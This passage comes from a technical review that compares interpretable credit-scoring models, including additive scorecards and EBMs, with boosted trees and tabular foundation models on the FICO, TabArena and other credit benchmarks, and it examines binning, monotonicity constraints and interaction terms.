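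To train the model, the team fits each subscale separately as a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, then fits the second layer to the subscales' outputs. In the 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues report that training both layers together gave almost identical results.

To explain a decision, the program picks the two subscales that contribute most, then the two largest factors in each. For Demo 1, the subscales are Delinquency, with 1.973 points, and Trade Open Time, with 1.947. The four reasons include an average account age of 48 months or less and an average account age of 69 months or less. The second is redundant because the ranges overlap, so a lender would have to merge the two before putting them in an adverse action notice.

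### Binning mattered more than the choice of model

The main comparison is in the 2021 paper. Chen and colleagues split the data into ten parts with equal shares of defaulters, trained each model on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, ten times over. They ran most models twice, once on the raw features and once on the yes/no features that binning produces. These are some of the average AUCs:

| Model | Raw features | Binned features |
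|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Boosted trees, a second program | 0.763 | 0.789 |
| CART | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

The single-layer model is a scorecard with monotonicity constraints and all 23 features in one list. It scores only 0.001 below the two-layer model, so the two-layer model's subscales make it easier to break into parts but not noticeably more accurate. The constraints did not reduce accuracy, since the unconstrained logistic regression on the same bins scores slightly lower.

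XGBoost beats logistic regression by 0.011 on raw features, but the two are 0.001 apart on binned features. Binning added 0.030 to logistic regression, 0.018 to XGBoost and 0.050 to the neural network, so data preparation mattered more in this experiment than the choice among the three models. Someone who compared raw logistic regression with binned XGBoost would find a gap of 0.029 and might attribute it to interpretability, though nearly all of it comes from not binning the features for logistic regression.

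The differences at the top of the table are small compared with the noise. AUC varied from fold to fold with a standard deviation of about 0.025, four times the lead of the two-layer model over binned XGBoost. All the models were evaluated on the same folds, so a paired test is fairer than comparing their differences with that spread. In that test, the two-layer model was significantly better than CART, random forests, the second boosting program and some of the neural networks. It is not reported to be significantly better than binned logistic regression or binned XGBoost.

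Binning helps logistic regression by letting it fit curves and handle missing codes sensibly. The gain for XGBoost is more surprising, because a tree uses only the order of a feature's values and could make all of the team's cuts, and thousands of others, on the raw data. Binning can only remove information, but that can still help if XGBoost was overfitting, because fewer possible cuts mean fewer chances to fit noise. More careful tuning should give the same gain.

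Another possibility is leakage. The team chose the cuts by how well they separated good borrowers from bad. If they did this once on the whole file, the cuts used the test cases' labels, and every binned score is a little too high. The paper is unclear on this point. Its method description has the cuts chosen on "training data", but its experiment description refers to a single dataset with transformed features. Leakage probably wouldn't change the ranking of the binned models much, since they all share the same bins, but it would exaggerate the difference between the raw and binned columns.

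### IBM's rules and an AUC of 0.621

In the same comparison, the IBM entry's accuracy is 0.711, not far below the two-layer model's 0.738, but its AUC is 0.621, the lowest of any model in the paper. Chen and colleagues explain that the rules output only yes or no, so they can't rank applicants. That is a fair criticism of the rules, but it can't account for an AUC this low.

Let s be the share of defaulters that a rule flags and t the share of good borrowers that it passes. Draw one defaulter and one good borrower at random. The rule puts them in the right order with probability st. It gives both the same answer with probability s(1 − t) + (1 − s)t, and such a tie counts as half. So

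AUC = st + ½[s(1 − t) + (1 − s)t] = (s + t) / 2

Because 52% of the borrowers in this file are defaulters, accuracy is 0.52s + 0.48t, which differs from the AUC by only 0.02(s − t). With an accuracy of 0.711, the AUC must therefore lie between about 0.70 and 0.72, whatever the balance between the two kinds of error.

Davis and colleagues trained a rule learner on the same data, and it found a single rule, which refuses anyone whose external risk estimate is below 72. The rule's accuracy was 70.71% and its AUC was 0.706. It missed 27.57% of defaulters and wrongly flagged 31.13% of good borrowers. The average of the shares it classified correctly in each group is also 0.706, which confirms the formula.

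Chen and colleagues don't explain how they computed 0.621. It must come from some score other than the rules' yes/no answers, or from a mistake. Mishandled ties don't produce it, since counting every tie as wrong gives at most 0.51 and counting every tie as right gives at least 0.91. A better estimate of the gap between IBM's rules and the two-layer model is about 0.095, about half the published 0.185. That is still a large loss, and it arises because the rules give 10,000 people only two different scores. A lender that wants to approve the safest 30% of applicants can't do it with a rule that splits them roughly in half.

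### Other teams' results on the same data

Rudin's own warning about publishing habits applies to the Duke table. Readers can check how well the Duke team tuned its black boxes against two later studies by teams with no stake in the two-layer model. Davis and colleagues, from MIT, FICO and Peking University, used five-fold cross-validation and were mainly interested in explaining neural networks. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 datasets, and tried up to 200 settings of each model on the training part of each split.

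| Model | AUC, Davis and colleagues | AUC, Erickson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no rule | 0.706 | – |
| Shallow optimal tree | 0.742 | – |
| Deep optimal tree | 0.745 | – |
| Logistic regression | – | 0.786 |
| Random forest | 0.798 | 0.792 |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.810 | – |
| EBM | – | 0.799 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.797 |
| CatBoost | – | 0.798 |
| LightGBM | – | 0.799 |
| Neural networks | 0.814 | 0.794 to 0.801 |
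| TabPFNv2, a tabular foundation model | – | 0.801 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because different benchmarks use different copies of the file under the same name. But some differences between columns are too big for that to explain. Duke's random forest reached 0.744 on raw features and 0.757 on binned ones, while Erickson and colleagues got 0.791 without any tuning. Their untuned XGBoost scored 0.794, compared with Duke's 0.782 on raw features. Duke's black-box models were therefore probably weaker than they needed to be, and the two-layer model's lead of 0.024 over XGBoost on raw features probably overstates its advantage.

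The Duke team's main conclusion still holds. In the results of Erickson and colleagues, the EBM ties with tuned LightGBM and is 0.002 behind the best black box, a gap smaller than the standard deviation across splits of about 0.005. The EBM did not use bins made in advance on the whole file, so a readable model can reach about 0.80 without leakage. With default settings, the EBM scored 0.799, while LightGBM and XGBoost scored 0.794. AutoGluon, which spent up to four hours combining many kinds of model, scored 0.798. Such different methods most likely score about the same because the 23 features contain little more predictive information.

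Plain logistic regression scores 0.015 below the best black box and 0.013 below the EBM. Most of that loss probably comes from fitting straight lines rather than from missing interactions, since an EBM without pair terms is also additive and the Duke scorecard has no interactions beyond those within a subscale.

Davis and colleagues interpret their results differently, writing that a neural network "outperforms" the two-layer model and that interpretability generally reduces performance. The network's accuracy was 74.75%, against 74.12% for the two-layer model, a difference of about 12 borrowers in a test set of 1,973. Its AUC was 0.004 higher, but the standard error of each AUC was about 0.008. The network also got its best result from features recoded by weight of evidence, which replaces each range of a feature with the logarithm of the ratio between the share of all good borrowers in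 that range and the share of all bad ones. With a simpler encoding, the network's AUC fell to 0.806, below the two-layer model's, so here too data preparation made more difference than the choice of model.

The evidence for a loss of accuracy is much stronger for rules and small trees. One or two rules classified 70.7% to 70.9% of cases correctly and a shallow optimal tree 72.3%, which is 2.5 to 4 points below the network. AUC was also lower than the network's, by 0.07 for the tree and 0.11 for the rules. The deep optimal tree is the most useful case because it had exactly the same accuracy as the two-layer model, 74.12%, but an AUC 0.065 lower. A yes/no rule with the same error rates would have an AUC of 0.740, and the tree's was 0.745, so the tree was good at sorting borrowers into two groups but hardly ranked them within each group.

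### Why other credit data may behave differently

A one-line rule on the external risk estimate alone gets about four-fifths of the best neural network's improvement over guessing. Guessing "default" for everyone is right 52% of the time, the rule is right 70.7% of the time, and the network is right 74.75% of the time. The ratings behind the estimate presumably already combined many raw facts, which leaves little for boosted trees to discover. The Duke model also depends on this estimate, so although the model's own arithmetic is fully open, the borrower can't see the formula for one of its inputs.

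Each fold has only about 8,900 training cases, so estimation error should also favor the simpler models. A bank can't tell from this file how the models would compare on two million loans. Screening may also help logistic regression. If FICO's rule removed the safest applicants, the remaining ones cover a narrower range of risk, and a straight line fits a short piece of a curve better than a long one.

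The data don't include application dates, so nobody can run an out-of-time test on them. Every result above comes from random splits of loans made in the same two years, well before the 2008 housing crash. The data therefore can't show whether a scorecard or a boosted model would have stayed more accurate through the crash, a question that matters a great deal to a home-equity lender.

Chen and colleagues tested one other dataset, German Credit, which has 1,000 applicants and 20 features. The two-layer model scored 0.807, logistic regression 0.801 and XGBoost 0.798, with deviations across folds of 0.025 to 0.036. The dataset is a tenth the size of FICO's, so it is an even easier test for simple models. They write that it remains unclear whether black boxes are also unnecessary for other applications in finance.

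## Open benchmarks of additive models against boosting

The FICO file is one table of about 10,000 people, and its external risk estimate already captures much of what a flexible model might find. A benchmark that runs the same models on many tables can show whether the small accuracy gap on that file is typical. Most credit benchmarks can't show this because they don't include an interpretable model that fits curves.

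### Credit benchmarks without additive models

In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and co-authors compared 41 classifiers on eight credit datasets. In 2021 Gunnarsson and co-authors tested two neural networks against logistic regression, a single decision tree, random forests and XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) cites both among the studies in which tree ensembles beat many neural networks on tabular data. It reports that Gunnarsson's team thought the promise of deep learning for lenders lay more in new kinds of data, such as text, than in the model itself.

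Neither study tested a GAM. Their interpretable models were logistic regression and ordinary trees, which are the most likely to lose. Rudin agrees that a trade-off appears when someone compares only linear models with the most complex ones, and these two studies come close to that. Their results show how much accuracy a lender loses by fitting straight lines. The loss from a model with readable curves could be much smaller, but these results can't show whether it is.

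The broadest recent comparison for credit still omits GAMs, EBMs and scorecards. Baesens and colleagues, who include Lessmann, ran 33 methods, including logistic regression, on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Their literature review does mention studies in which GAMs and other readable models lost little accuracy.

### How TabArena compares models

TabArena, which supplied one of the checks on the FICO results, includes the EBM. Erickson and colleagues started from 1,053 datasets used in 14 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Software could only remove duplicates and filter by size, so people reviewed the rest individually. They kept a dataset if it posed a real prediction task, had between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and suited a random split into training and test cases. The last condition excludes out-of-time tests. In 2026 the maintainers of TabArena added BeyondArena, which covers datasets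 unsuited to random splits.

For each model and dataset, the procedure has four steps.

1. Cut the data into three parts, train on two and test on the third, and rotate so that each part serves once as the test. Repeat with new random cuts, three times in all for most datasets and ten times for those under 2,500 rows. This gives 9 or 30 tests.
2. On each training set, try the model's default settings and 200 random alternatives.
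3. For every setting, cut the training set into eight and fit eight copies of the model, each leaving out one eighth. Score each copy on the rows it did not see.
4. Keep the setting with the best score and average the predictions of its eight copies on the test rows.

Evaluating one model on one larger dataset therefore takes up to 201 × 8 × 9 = 14,472 fits and produces the model's "tuned" score. TabArena also reports a "tuned and ensembled" score, which averages several settings.

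Rudin complained that researchers tune their own method in benchmarks and neglect its rivals. In TabArena, the EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search for their model, while the TabArena team built the ranges for boosted trees from earlier work and its own additions. Several team members declared an interest in competing models, including TabPFNv2, TabICL and AutoGluon, and nobody declared one in the EBM. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain any good result for the EBM in TabArena.

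Even a careful benchmark can understate how well a simple model performs. Between the first and revised versions of the results, the tuned AUC of k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, rose from 0.672 to 0.858 on one credit dataset. Logistic regression rose from 0.780 to 0.787 on another. The boosted models' scores stayed the same.

### Results on credit and banking tables

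The table gives tuned AUCs, averaged over the 9 or 30 tests. The team did not tune TabICL, a foundation model, so the table gives its default score. The last column is the EBM's accuracy gap.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | Best other black box | EBM's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 (TabM) | 0.002 |
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 (TabM, TabICL) | 0.005 |
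| German credit | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.792 (XGBoost, LightGBM) | 0.013 |
| Is this a good customer? | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.743 | 0.744 (TabICL) | −0.001 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.961 | 0.979 (TabPFNv2) | 0.017 |
| Taiwanese bankruptcies | 0.938 | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.944 (TabICL) | 0.004 |
| Bank customer churn | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.874 (TabPFNv2) | 0.010 |

TabM is a neural network that trains many slightly different versions of itself at once. The logistic regression figure for bank churn comes from the first version of the results.

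Give Me Some Credit and the Taiwan card data are the best evidence for consumer lending, because they are large and their scores vary little between splits, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.004. Logistic regression trails the best black box by 0.026 on the first and 0.043 on the second, while the EBM trails it by 0.002 and 0.005. The EBM therefore closes about nine-tenths of the gap, much as it did on the FICO data.

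The result on Give Me Some Credit is more informative because the dataset is large. It has 150,000 borrowers, so each model trains on about 100,000, ten times as many as in the FICO tests. At that size, estimation error should be small, and a boosted model should be able to use whatever extra flexibility helps. Logistic regression falls clearly behind boosting, but the EBM doesn't. The EBM could still fall behind on data with more features, since this dataset has only ten and therefore only 45 possible pairs of features.

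The order is different on German credit, where CatBoost scored highest, followed by logistic regression and then the EBM. But the dataset has only 1,000 applicants, and scores vary between splits by about 0.02, more than any difference between models in the row. Tuning lowered the EBM's AUC from 0.790 with default settings to 0.782 on German credit, and from 0.751 to 0.745 on the good-customer data. The default EBM's 0.751 was the highest AUC any model reached on that dataset under any settings.

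The likely reason is noise in the tuning. With about 670 training rows and 200 defaulters, a validation AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the best-scoring of 201 settings ranks first partly by chance. A lender with a small portfolio may do better with an EBM's default settings.

The bankruptcy datasets concern companies and consist mainly of accounting ratios. Even logistic regression is within 0.006 of the best model on the Taiwanese dataset, but it is 0.092 behind on the Polish one. The EBM matches CatBoost on the Polish data but is 0.017 behind TabPFNv2, so comparing it only with boosting would miss its loss to a newer kind of black-box model. One possible explanation for this gap is that ratios built from the same balance-sheet items combine in smooth ways that step functions approximate poorly, which would handicap both the EBM and boosted trees.

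The churn data resemble a bank's other customer tables, although churn (a customer leaving the bank) is not a credit outcome. Logistic regression trails the best model by 0.101, the largest gap in the table, and the EBM trails it by 0.010.

The last column compares the EBM with whichever of a dozen or more black boxes scored highest on the test data. This slightly exaggerates the gap, particularly on small datasets, because a lender would have to choose its black box before seeing the test results. The team also did no feature engineering. The logistic regression in the table uses features much as they come, with no hand-made ranges, so its losses are not those of a scorecard. On the FICO data, binning alone brought logistic regression level with XGBoost, but TabArena can't show whether it would do the same on the Taiwan card data.

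### Where additive models clearly lose

The EBM does much worse on some of the other datasets. The in-vehicle coupon data record whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee house, bar or restaurant, given the time of day, the destination, who is in the car and how often the driver visits such places. Logistic regression scores 0.735, the EBM 0.807, LightGBM 0.844 and TabM 0.851. The EBM closes only about 60% of the gap between logistic regression and TabM, the best model.

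A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose that drivers are either coffee-house regulars or bar regulars, in equal numbers, and that they accept coupons at these rates:

| | Coffee coupon | Bar coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee-house regular | 80% | 30% |
| Bar regular | 30% | 80% |

Each kind of driver accepts 55% of coupons on average, and drivers accept each kind of coupon 55% of the time. A model that adds one effect for the driver and one for the coupon therefore estimates no effect for either. It predicts 55% for all four combinations of driver and coupon and ranks them no better than guessing, however flexible its curves are. Adding one two-feature term solves the problem, because it can give each combination its own value.

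The EBM includes terms for pairs of features, which is probably why it beats logistic regression so easily here. Nearly all the coupon features are categories, and logistic regression can already give each category its own weight, so better curves can add little. The EBM probably still misses interactions among three or more features, as well as pairs that its program did not select. For example, a coffee coupon may appeal to a regular only in the morning and only on the way to work. A boosted tree with four levels of tests can represent that directly, while an EBM has to approximate it with pairs.

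The EBM also falls behind when labels have little noise. In a wind-tunnel dataset on airfoil noise, where physics largely determines the answer, its typical error is 1.96 decibels, compared with 1.33 for CatBoost and 1.11 for TabPFNv2. This fits Rudin's view that complex models are worth using when outcomes are predictable. The coupon data fit that view less well. Whether a driver would accept a coupon is a noisy human choice, but interactions still matter, and the EBM trails LightGBM by 0.037.

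Credit data could in theory have the same structure. But on the consumer credit tables in TabArena that are large enough to show a difference, models that can use any interaction gain at most a few thousandths over the EBM. A 2025 comparison by Sven Kruschel and co-authors tested seven GAMs and seven other models on twenty datasets, with 68,500 runs including cross-validation repeats. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. That overall conclusion is less useful to a lender than the rows for individual datasets above, because the coupon result shows how far a single dataset can depart from it.

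### Is the benchmarked EBM still readable?

A lender that wants the accuracy reported in TabArena needs the model that achieved it, which is harder to interpret than a plain GAM.

An EBM program adds two-feature terms after fitting the single-feature curves. It ranks the possible pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error and adds the best ones. The Taiwan card data have 23 features and so 253 possible pairs. An EBM with 20 of those pairs would have 43 charts, 20 of which are colored grids.

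The grids also make the curves ambiguous. For any function h of the first feature,

f₁(x₁) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [f₁₂(x₁, x₂) − h(x₁)]

so the same predictions can come from different charts. A curve for card use might look flat only because the grid for card use and recent accounts contains most of the effect. The usual remedy is a convention that moves as much as possible into the curves, leaving each grid with an average of zero along every row and column. Even then, a term for two features contributes a single number to the score. A lender that writes an adverse action notice must either name the combination as a reason or decide how to divide the number between the two features.

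The second complication is the averaging. TabArena's tuned EBM consists of eight copies, each with its own curves, and its prediction is the average of their eight probabilities. Whether anyone can still read the result depends on what the software averages. Write the log-odds from copy j as

zⱼ(x) = bⱼ + fⱼ₁(x₁) + … + fⱼₖ(xₖ)

Averaging the eight log-odds gives another EBM, whose starting value is the average of the eight starting values and whose curve for each feature is the average of that feature's eight curves. The EBM program combines its internal copies this way. Averaging the probabilities does not give an EBM, because each copy's sum passes through the logistic function first, and the average of the eight results is not the logistic function of any single sum of feature curves.

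Two copies of an additive model each use two yes/no features, a late payment and heavy card use. Both copies start at −3. The first adds 1.2 for a late payment and 0.8 for heavy use, and the second adds 0.8 for a late payment and 1.2 for heavy use.

| Borrower | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Average probability | Log-odds of that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | −3.000 |
| Late payment only | 14.2% | 10.0% | 12.1% | −1.985 |
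| Both | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% | −1.000 |

In the averaged model, a late payment adds 1.015 to the log-odds of a borrower with light card use and 0.985 to those of a borrower with heavy use. Neither copy of the model contains an interaction, but their average does, so no single chart for late payments can describe it exactly. If the software had averaged the log-odds, a late payment would add 1.0 for both borrowers.

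The distortion here is about 0.03. It would usually be small in TabArena too, because any two of the eight copies share six-sevenths of their training rows and so should have similar curves. A lender can avoid the distortion by averaging the curves, probably with almost no change in AUC. The averaged curves may have more steps than any one copy's, because the copies place their cuts differently.

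Averaging several settings as well raised the EBM's AUC by only 0.005 on German credit and by 0.003 or less on the other six tables, so a lender can skip that step with little loss in AUC.

### Tabular foundation models

The gap between black-box and interpretable models widens if the best black-box score rises and the interpretable models don't improve. Tabular foundation models are the main reason that score might have risen since 2025. To build one, developers generate a very large number of artificial tables, each from a randomly drawn mechanism that links features to labels. They hide some labels in each table and train one neural network to predict them from the rest. A lender then gives the network its past loans, their outcomes and the new applicants, and the network returns probabilities for the applicants in a single pass.

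Most evidence about these models comes from general benchmarks. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the TabArena leaderboard for 36 small datasets as of 10 June 2026. The leaderboard ranks models by Elo rating, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten of eleven comparisons. TabPFN-3 has a rating of 1,642, TabICLv2 1,575, LightGBM 1,389 and CatBoost 1,362. TabPFN-3's lead over LightGBM implies that it wins about 81% of their comparisons. But Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, so a lead of 0.001 in AUC counts as much as one of 0.04.

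Newer models may be further ahead. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, October 2026) ranked LimiX-2 and TabPFN-3.5 far above CatBoost on 19 datasets. It also ranked XGBoost below logistic regression, so the boosted models may not have been tested fairly.

Baesens and colleagues benchmarked models on 14 credit default datasets, two of them proprietary, using five-fold cross-validation and averaging AUC across the datasets.

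| Model | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.757 |
| TabICL | 0.753 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 |

CatBoost is the best of the conventional models, but it had the highest AUC on only four of the 70 test folds, compared with 25 for TabPFN-3 and 21 for TabICLv2. The 0.014 lead over CatBoost is therefore small but regular, and it is larger than the EBM's gap on most of the credit tables in TabArena.

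The foundation models help most when data are scarce. In a second experiment, Baesens and colleagues drew samples of various sizes from nine large datasets. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. With 30,000 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.763 and CatBoost 0.754, narrowing the lead from 0.023 to 0.009. This is plausible, since knowledge from pretraining matters less as a lender collects more of its own records. However, the samples came from large portfolios, and naturally small portfolios may behave differently.

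The comparison may somewhat favor the foundation models. Each boosted model had 20 tuning trials in the main benchmark and none in the second experiment, compared with 200 settings in TabArena. In datasets with more than 99 features, the researchers replaced the features with at most 99 principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the originals. Trees split on one column at a time, so a threshold such as "two or more late payments" is hard to find when each column mixes many features. This may have affected up to three of the 14 datasets.

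None of these studies compared an EBM with TabPFN-3 on credit data, so the gap between them has to be estimated. If an EBM is about 0.002 behind CatBoost, as on Give Me Some Credit and the Taiwan card data, and CatBoost is 0.009 to 0.014 behind TabPFN-3, the EBM is between 0.01 and 0.02 behind TabPFN-3. This estimate is rough because it adds results from different datasets and different tuning, but it suggests that foundation models have increased the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model from almost nothing to an amount a large lender might notice.

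The higher AUC comes with worse calibration. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, and TabICLv2 underestimated it on 13. CatBoost overestimated it by 1.27 points on average, and logistic regression was off by only 0.08. Lenders can ignore this if they only use the score to rank applicants, but they would have to recalibrate the probabilities, which is routine, before using them to set interest rates or capital reserves.

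Foundation models are also harder to explain than boosted trees, because every prediction depends on the whole table of past loans as well as on the network. Some researchers are trying to open them up. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last layer of TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes:

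ŷ(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. A borrower who resembles the applicant gets a large weight. An analyst can see which past borrowers drove a score, but not how the network determined that they were similar. An adverse action notice must describe the factors actually scored, so a list of similar borrowers is not enough. Miftachov and colleagues report accuracy on a par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. They also describe GAMformer, a foundation model that outputs one curve per feature. A lender could read those curves as it reads a GAM's, but neither TabArena's original 16 models nor the 33 methods in the credit benchmark include GAMformer.

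## What each restriction costs: direction, interactions, number of features and tree size

The benchmarks compare models that differ in several ways at once. An EBM limits interactions, but it also takes smaller steps than XGBoost and cuts its features differently, so a gap of 0.005 between them could come from any of these differences. Experiments that add one restriction to a model and hold the rest fixed can separate the causes.

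In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) measure how restricted a model is by counting the features it uses, the pairs of features that interact in it, and the features whose effect isn't monotone. For a single decision tree, the number of leaves matters too.

### Direction

XGBoost enforces a monotonicity constraint while it builds each tree. Suppose predicted risk may only rise with the share of card limits in use, and the program is splitting a group of 70 borrowers whose current predictions are all 20%.

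| Share of card limits in use | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| below 30% | 30 | 4 |
| 30% to 89% | 20 | 10 |
| 90% or more | 20 | 3 |

With the usual leaf formula and λ = 1, a cut at 90% would give the lower group a value of 0.44 and the upper group −0.24. Risk would then fall as card use rises, so the program discards this cut. A cut at 30% gives −0.34 below and 0.68 above, which the constraint allows. The program then keeps every later leaf on the low side at or below the midpoint, 0.17, and every later leaf on the high side at or above it. Without these limits, a later split on another feature could push a leaf on the low side above one on the high side. Because every tree obeys the constraint, the sum of the trees does too.

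The constrained tree gives the 40 borrowers above 30% the same value, although ten of the middle 20 defaulted and only three of the top 20 did. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, in which case the constraint has prevented an error. If the difference held for 20,000 borrowers, perhaps because many of the heaviest users pay their cards off every month, the constraint would have removed a real pattern.

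Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the cost by fitting gradient boosting with and without constraints on five credit datasets, in XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Both versions had the same training cases, test cases and grid of settings. The cost is a relative loss:

cost = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints

The table gives averages over the three programs. In the last column, Koklev deliberately reversed every constraint, in XGBoost only.

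| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | AUC loss | Increase in Brier score | AUC loss, reversed constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |

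At AUCs similar to those in TabArena, the loss is under 0.002 on Give Me Some Credit, about 0.009 on the Taiwan data and about 0.023 on the Polish data. The only out-of-time test uses loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, with loans from 2007 to 2015 for training and from 2017 and 2018 for testing, and the constraints cause almost no loss there.

To estimate the uncertainty, Koklev computed both models' scores on the same 1,000 random resamples of each test set. On the German data, all three intervals include zero, and the widest runs from a gain of 1.0% to a loss of 3.2%. Each dataset has only one split into training and test cases, so the intervals leave out the variation between splits.

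The Taiwan figure probably overstates how much accuracy a sensible constraint would lose. Koklev required risk to rise with the client's credit limit, reasoning that larger exposure goes with more default. In these data, clients with higher limits default less often, presumably because the bank gave high limits to people it already trusted. A model constrained in the wrong direction can do little with the feature except ignore it. This also explains the last column of the table, since reversing the constraints on Give Me Some Credit has nearly the same effect as deleting six of its ten features.

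Koklev attributes the large loss on the Polish data to constraining 41 features on a moderate sample, which restricts the model more than the data can support. But restrictions usually help on small samples by lowering the estimation error, so a shortage of data is an odd explanation. Reversing all 41 constraints only raised XGBoost's loss from 2.3% to about 4%, so the original directions can't have been much better than the opposite ones. The loss may instead arise because accounting ratios don't have a monotone relationship with risk. A high ratio of sales to assets, for example, can mean an efficient company or one that has sold its assets to pay its debts.

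The Polish data also show a much larger loss in Brier score than in AUC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Koklev treats it as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on how well a model separates the two outcomes. Here are two made-up models that score 1,000 companies, 50 of which go bankrupt.

| | Top group | Everyone else | AUC | Brier score |
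|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 companies, 25 bankrupt | 975 companies, 25 bankrupt | 0.750 | 0.0244 |
| Model B | 29 companies, 25 bankrupt | 971 companies, 25 bankrupt | 0.748 | 0.0278 |

Both models predict each group's actual bankruptcy rate, so both are perfectly calibrated. Model B's top group includes four healthy companies. This lowers its AUC by only 0.002, because there are 950 healthy companies in total, but raises its Brier score by 14%. Something similar probably happened on the Polish data, where the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends mostly on the cases ranked riskiest, fell by 14% to 16%. A bank that uses its score to refuse the riskiest few percent of companies would lose more than one would expect from a 2.4% loss of AUC.

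Boosted trees remain a black box even with correct constraints. An analyst knows that one more late payment can't lower the predicted risk, but how much it raises the risk depends on how hundreds of trees combine it with the borrower's other features. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a model with few features, few interactions and only monotone effects can still be complex, though they expect it to be much easier to summarize.

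### Interactions

The log-odds from any model can be split into a constant, an effect for each feature, an extra effect for each pair of features, and then terms for three or more:

z(x) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

A plain GAM keeps only the constant and the single-feature effects, an EBM can add some of the pairs, and boosted trees can use every term. Suppose that a lender has equal numbers of borrowers in four groups with these log-odds of default:

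| | Small loan | Large loan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| High income | −2.4 | −2.0 | −2.2 |
| Average | −2.0 | −1.2 | −1.6 |

The constant is −1.6. A low income adds 0.6 and a high income subtracts 0.6, while a large loan adds 0.4 and a small one subtracts 0.4. For low earners with large loans, the constant and these two effects add up to −0.6. The true value is −0.4, so the pair effect is 0.2. It is also 0.2 for high earners with small loans, and −0.2 for the other two groups.

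Without the pair effect, the predicted risk for low earners with large loans drops from 40% to 35%, and a lender that set interest rates by the prediction would charge them too little. But the four groups stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Leaving out an interaction lowers AUC only if it reverses the order of some borrowers. In a model with many features, this will happen to a few people whose scores are close together, which helps explain why additive models lose so little AUC on credit data.

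Schwartz and colleagues tested pair terms on Lending Club loans, with training data up to July 2015 and test data from then until December 2018. They fitted EBMs with between zero and nine pairs. The largest improvement in any measure was 0.4%, in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one cut-off. In their pair chart for income and loan amount, small loans to high earners seemed riskier than large loans to low earners, which they took to contradict financial reasoning. But the pair effect may only be a correction to the separate effects of income and loan amount. In the example above, the safest of the four groups has a pair effect of +0.2, so a reader who saw only the pair chart would wrongly conclude that this group was risky.

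Penalized logistic tree regression (PLTR), described earlier, adds yes/no rules for single features and for pairs to a logistic regression. The pair rules come from trees with two splits. According to *GAM(L)A* (2022), which proposes a related model, the program keeps only one of the two leaves that involve both features. With 23 features this produces 23 single rules and 253 pair rules, too many to read. The penalty then has to remove most of them. A common choice is the adaptive lasso, which first fits all the weights roughly and then minimizes

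log-loss + λ Σ |θᵥ| / |θᵥ⁰|

where θᵥ⁰ is the rough weight of rule v and θᵥ its final weight. Rules with small rough weights face a heavy penalty, so most of them end at exactly zero.

*Machine Learning for Credit Scoring* (Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues, 2022) found PLTR significantly more accurate than logistic regression and competitive with random forests, in simulations and on four datasets of real loan defaults. Boosting, however, usually outperforms random forests on credit data. When Schwartz and colleagues tested PLTR on the Lending Club data, it performed worse than both XGBoost and the EBM. A likely reason is that one threshold per feature approximates a curve only roughly, whereas an EBM can use hundreds of steps.

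A hybrid model keeps the scorecard and lets boosted trees correct it. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, start from a logistic regression on binned features and train XGBoost on its errors, y − p. The final prediction is

p(hybrid) = p(scorecard) + α × predicted error

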